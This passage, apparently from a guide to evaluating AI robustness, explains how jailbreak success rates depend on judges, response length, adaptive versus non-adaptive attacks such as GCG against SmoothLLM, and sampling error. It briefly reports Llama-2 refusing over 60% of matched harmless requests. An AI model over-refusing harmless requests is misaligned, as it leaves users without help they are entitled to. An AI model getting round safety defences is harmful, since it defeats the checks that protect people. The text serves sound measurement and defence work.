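With the same responses and a true rate of 10%, the reported rate can range from 12% to 67% depending on the judge. These calculations assume that the judges' error rates carry over to other responses, which they may not. A third of the test responses were to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the HarmBench classifier did badly on those. On 1,361 responses to harmful requests, Souly and colleagues found that the classifier overrated attacks by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the search for refusal phrases overrated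 them by 0.484.

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one model, the judge recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the other, it recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

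Judges also disagree because they measure different things. A response that isn't a refusal can still be useless. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the responses were mostly empty or incoherent. Their own score is 0 for a refusal and otherwise the average of two ratings, one for how specific the response is and one for how convincing. An average score of 0.4 is not the same as a 40% success rate, because it could mean that 40% of responses were fully useful or that every response was slightly useful.

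Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates can change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge searches for fixed phrases. HarmBench sets this number at 512, while JailbreakBench uses 150 by default.

A model may also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. In tests by Chao and colleagues, no PAIR attack succeeded on Llama-2, but the model refused more than 60% of the matched harmless requests.

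### What the attacker knows about the defence

Testing a defence with an attack made for an undefended model can greatly overstate the defence's value. Chao and colleagues generated GCG attacks on undefended Vicuna, which succeeded 80% of the time. When they sent the same prompts to Vicuna with SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters copies of the prompt, the success rate fell to 4%. They note that this is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because they did not adapt the prompts to get around SmoothLLM.

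A defence with near-perfect results in non-adaptive tests can still show a high attack success rate under adaptive attacks, as Thapliyal's detector did in 2026. Both results can be accurate, but only the adaptive one is relevant when an attacker can study the defence.

### Sampling error

A perfect score on a small test doesn't prove that a detector is perfect. If a detector misses a fraction p of harmful requests, the probability that it misses none of 100 independent harmful requests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For p = 3%, this is about 5%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% at the 95% confidence level. A detector that misses 1% would get a perfect score more than a third of the time.

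For larger tests, the corresponding limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one request in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 independent requests without a miss.

Repeating the same requests in different forms adds less information than new requests would. Thapliyal wrapped 100 requests in six kinds of attack, but the 600 resulting prompts are not independent, because a detector that recognises a request in one form may well recognise it in the others. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the detector will face. It can't correct for requests that were already in the training data, or for an attacker who searches for the detector's mistakes.

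Small differences between attacks or models often fall within sampling error. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 3 of 100 requests against Llama-2 and 4 of 100 against GPT-4. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so this result doesn't show that either model is safer.

Image test sets are usually large enough to detect differences of one or two points. With 10,000 images, the sampling error in an accuracy of 75% is about 0.8 points either way. The increase from 73.71% to 75.28% is therefore probably not due to chance, although a better attack could change both figures.

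### What to report with a percentage

A reader can compare a robustness percentage with another only if the report states:

- whether it is a certified accuracy, an accuracy under attack or an attack success rate, and what it counts in the denominator;
- which inputs the researchers tested, how many there were, how they chose them, and whether any were in the training data;
- which changes the attacker could make, including the distance and radius where they apply;
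- which attacks they ran, how many tries each had, and whether the attacks were adaptive;
- which trained model produced the figure, and that model's accuracy or refusal rate on ordinary inputs;
- for language models, who or what judged success, how often that judge errs on the model in question, and how long the responses could be;
- the sampling error.
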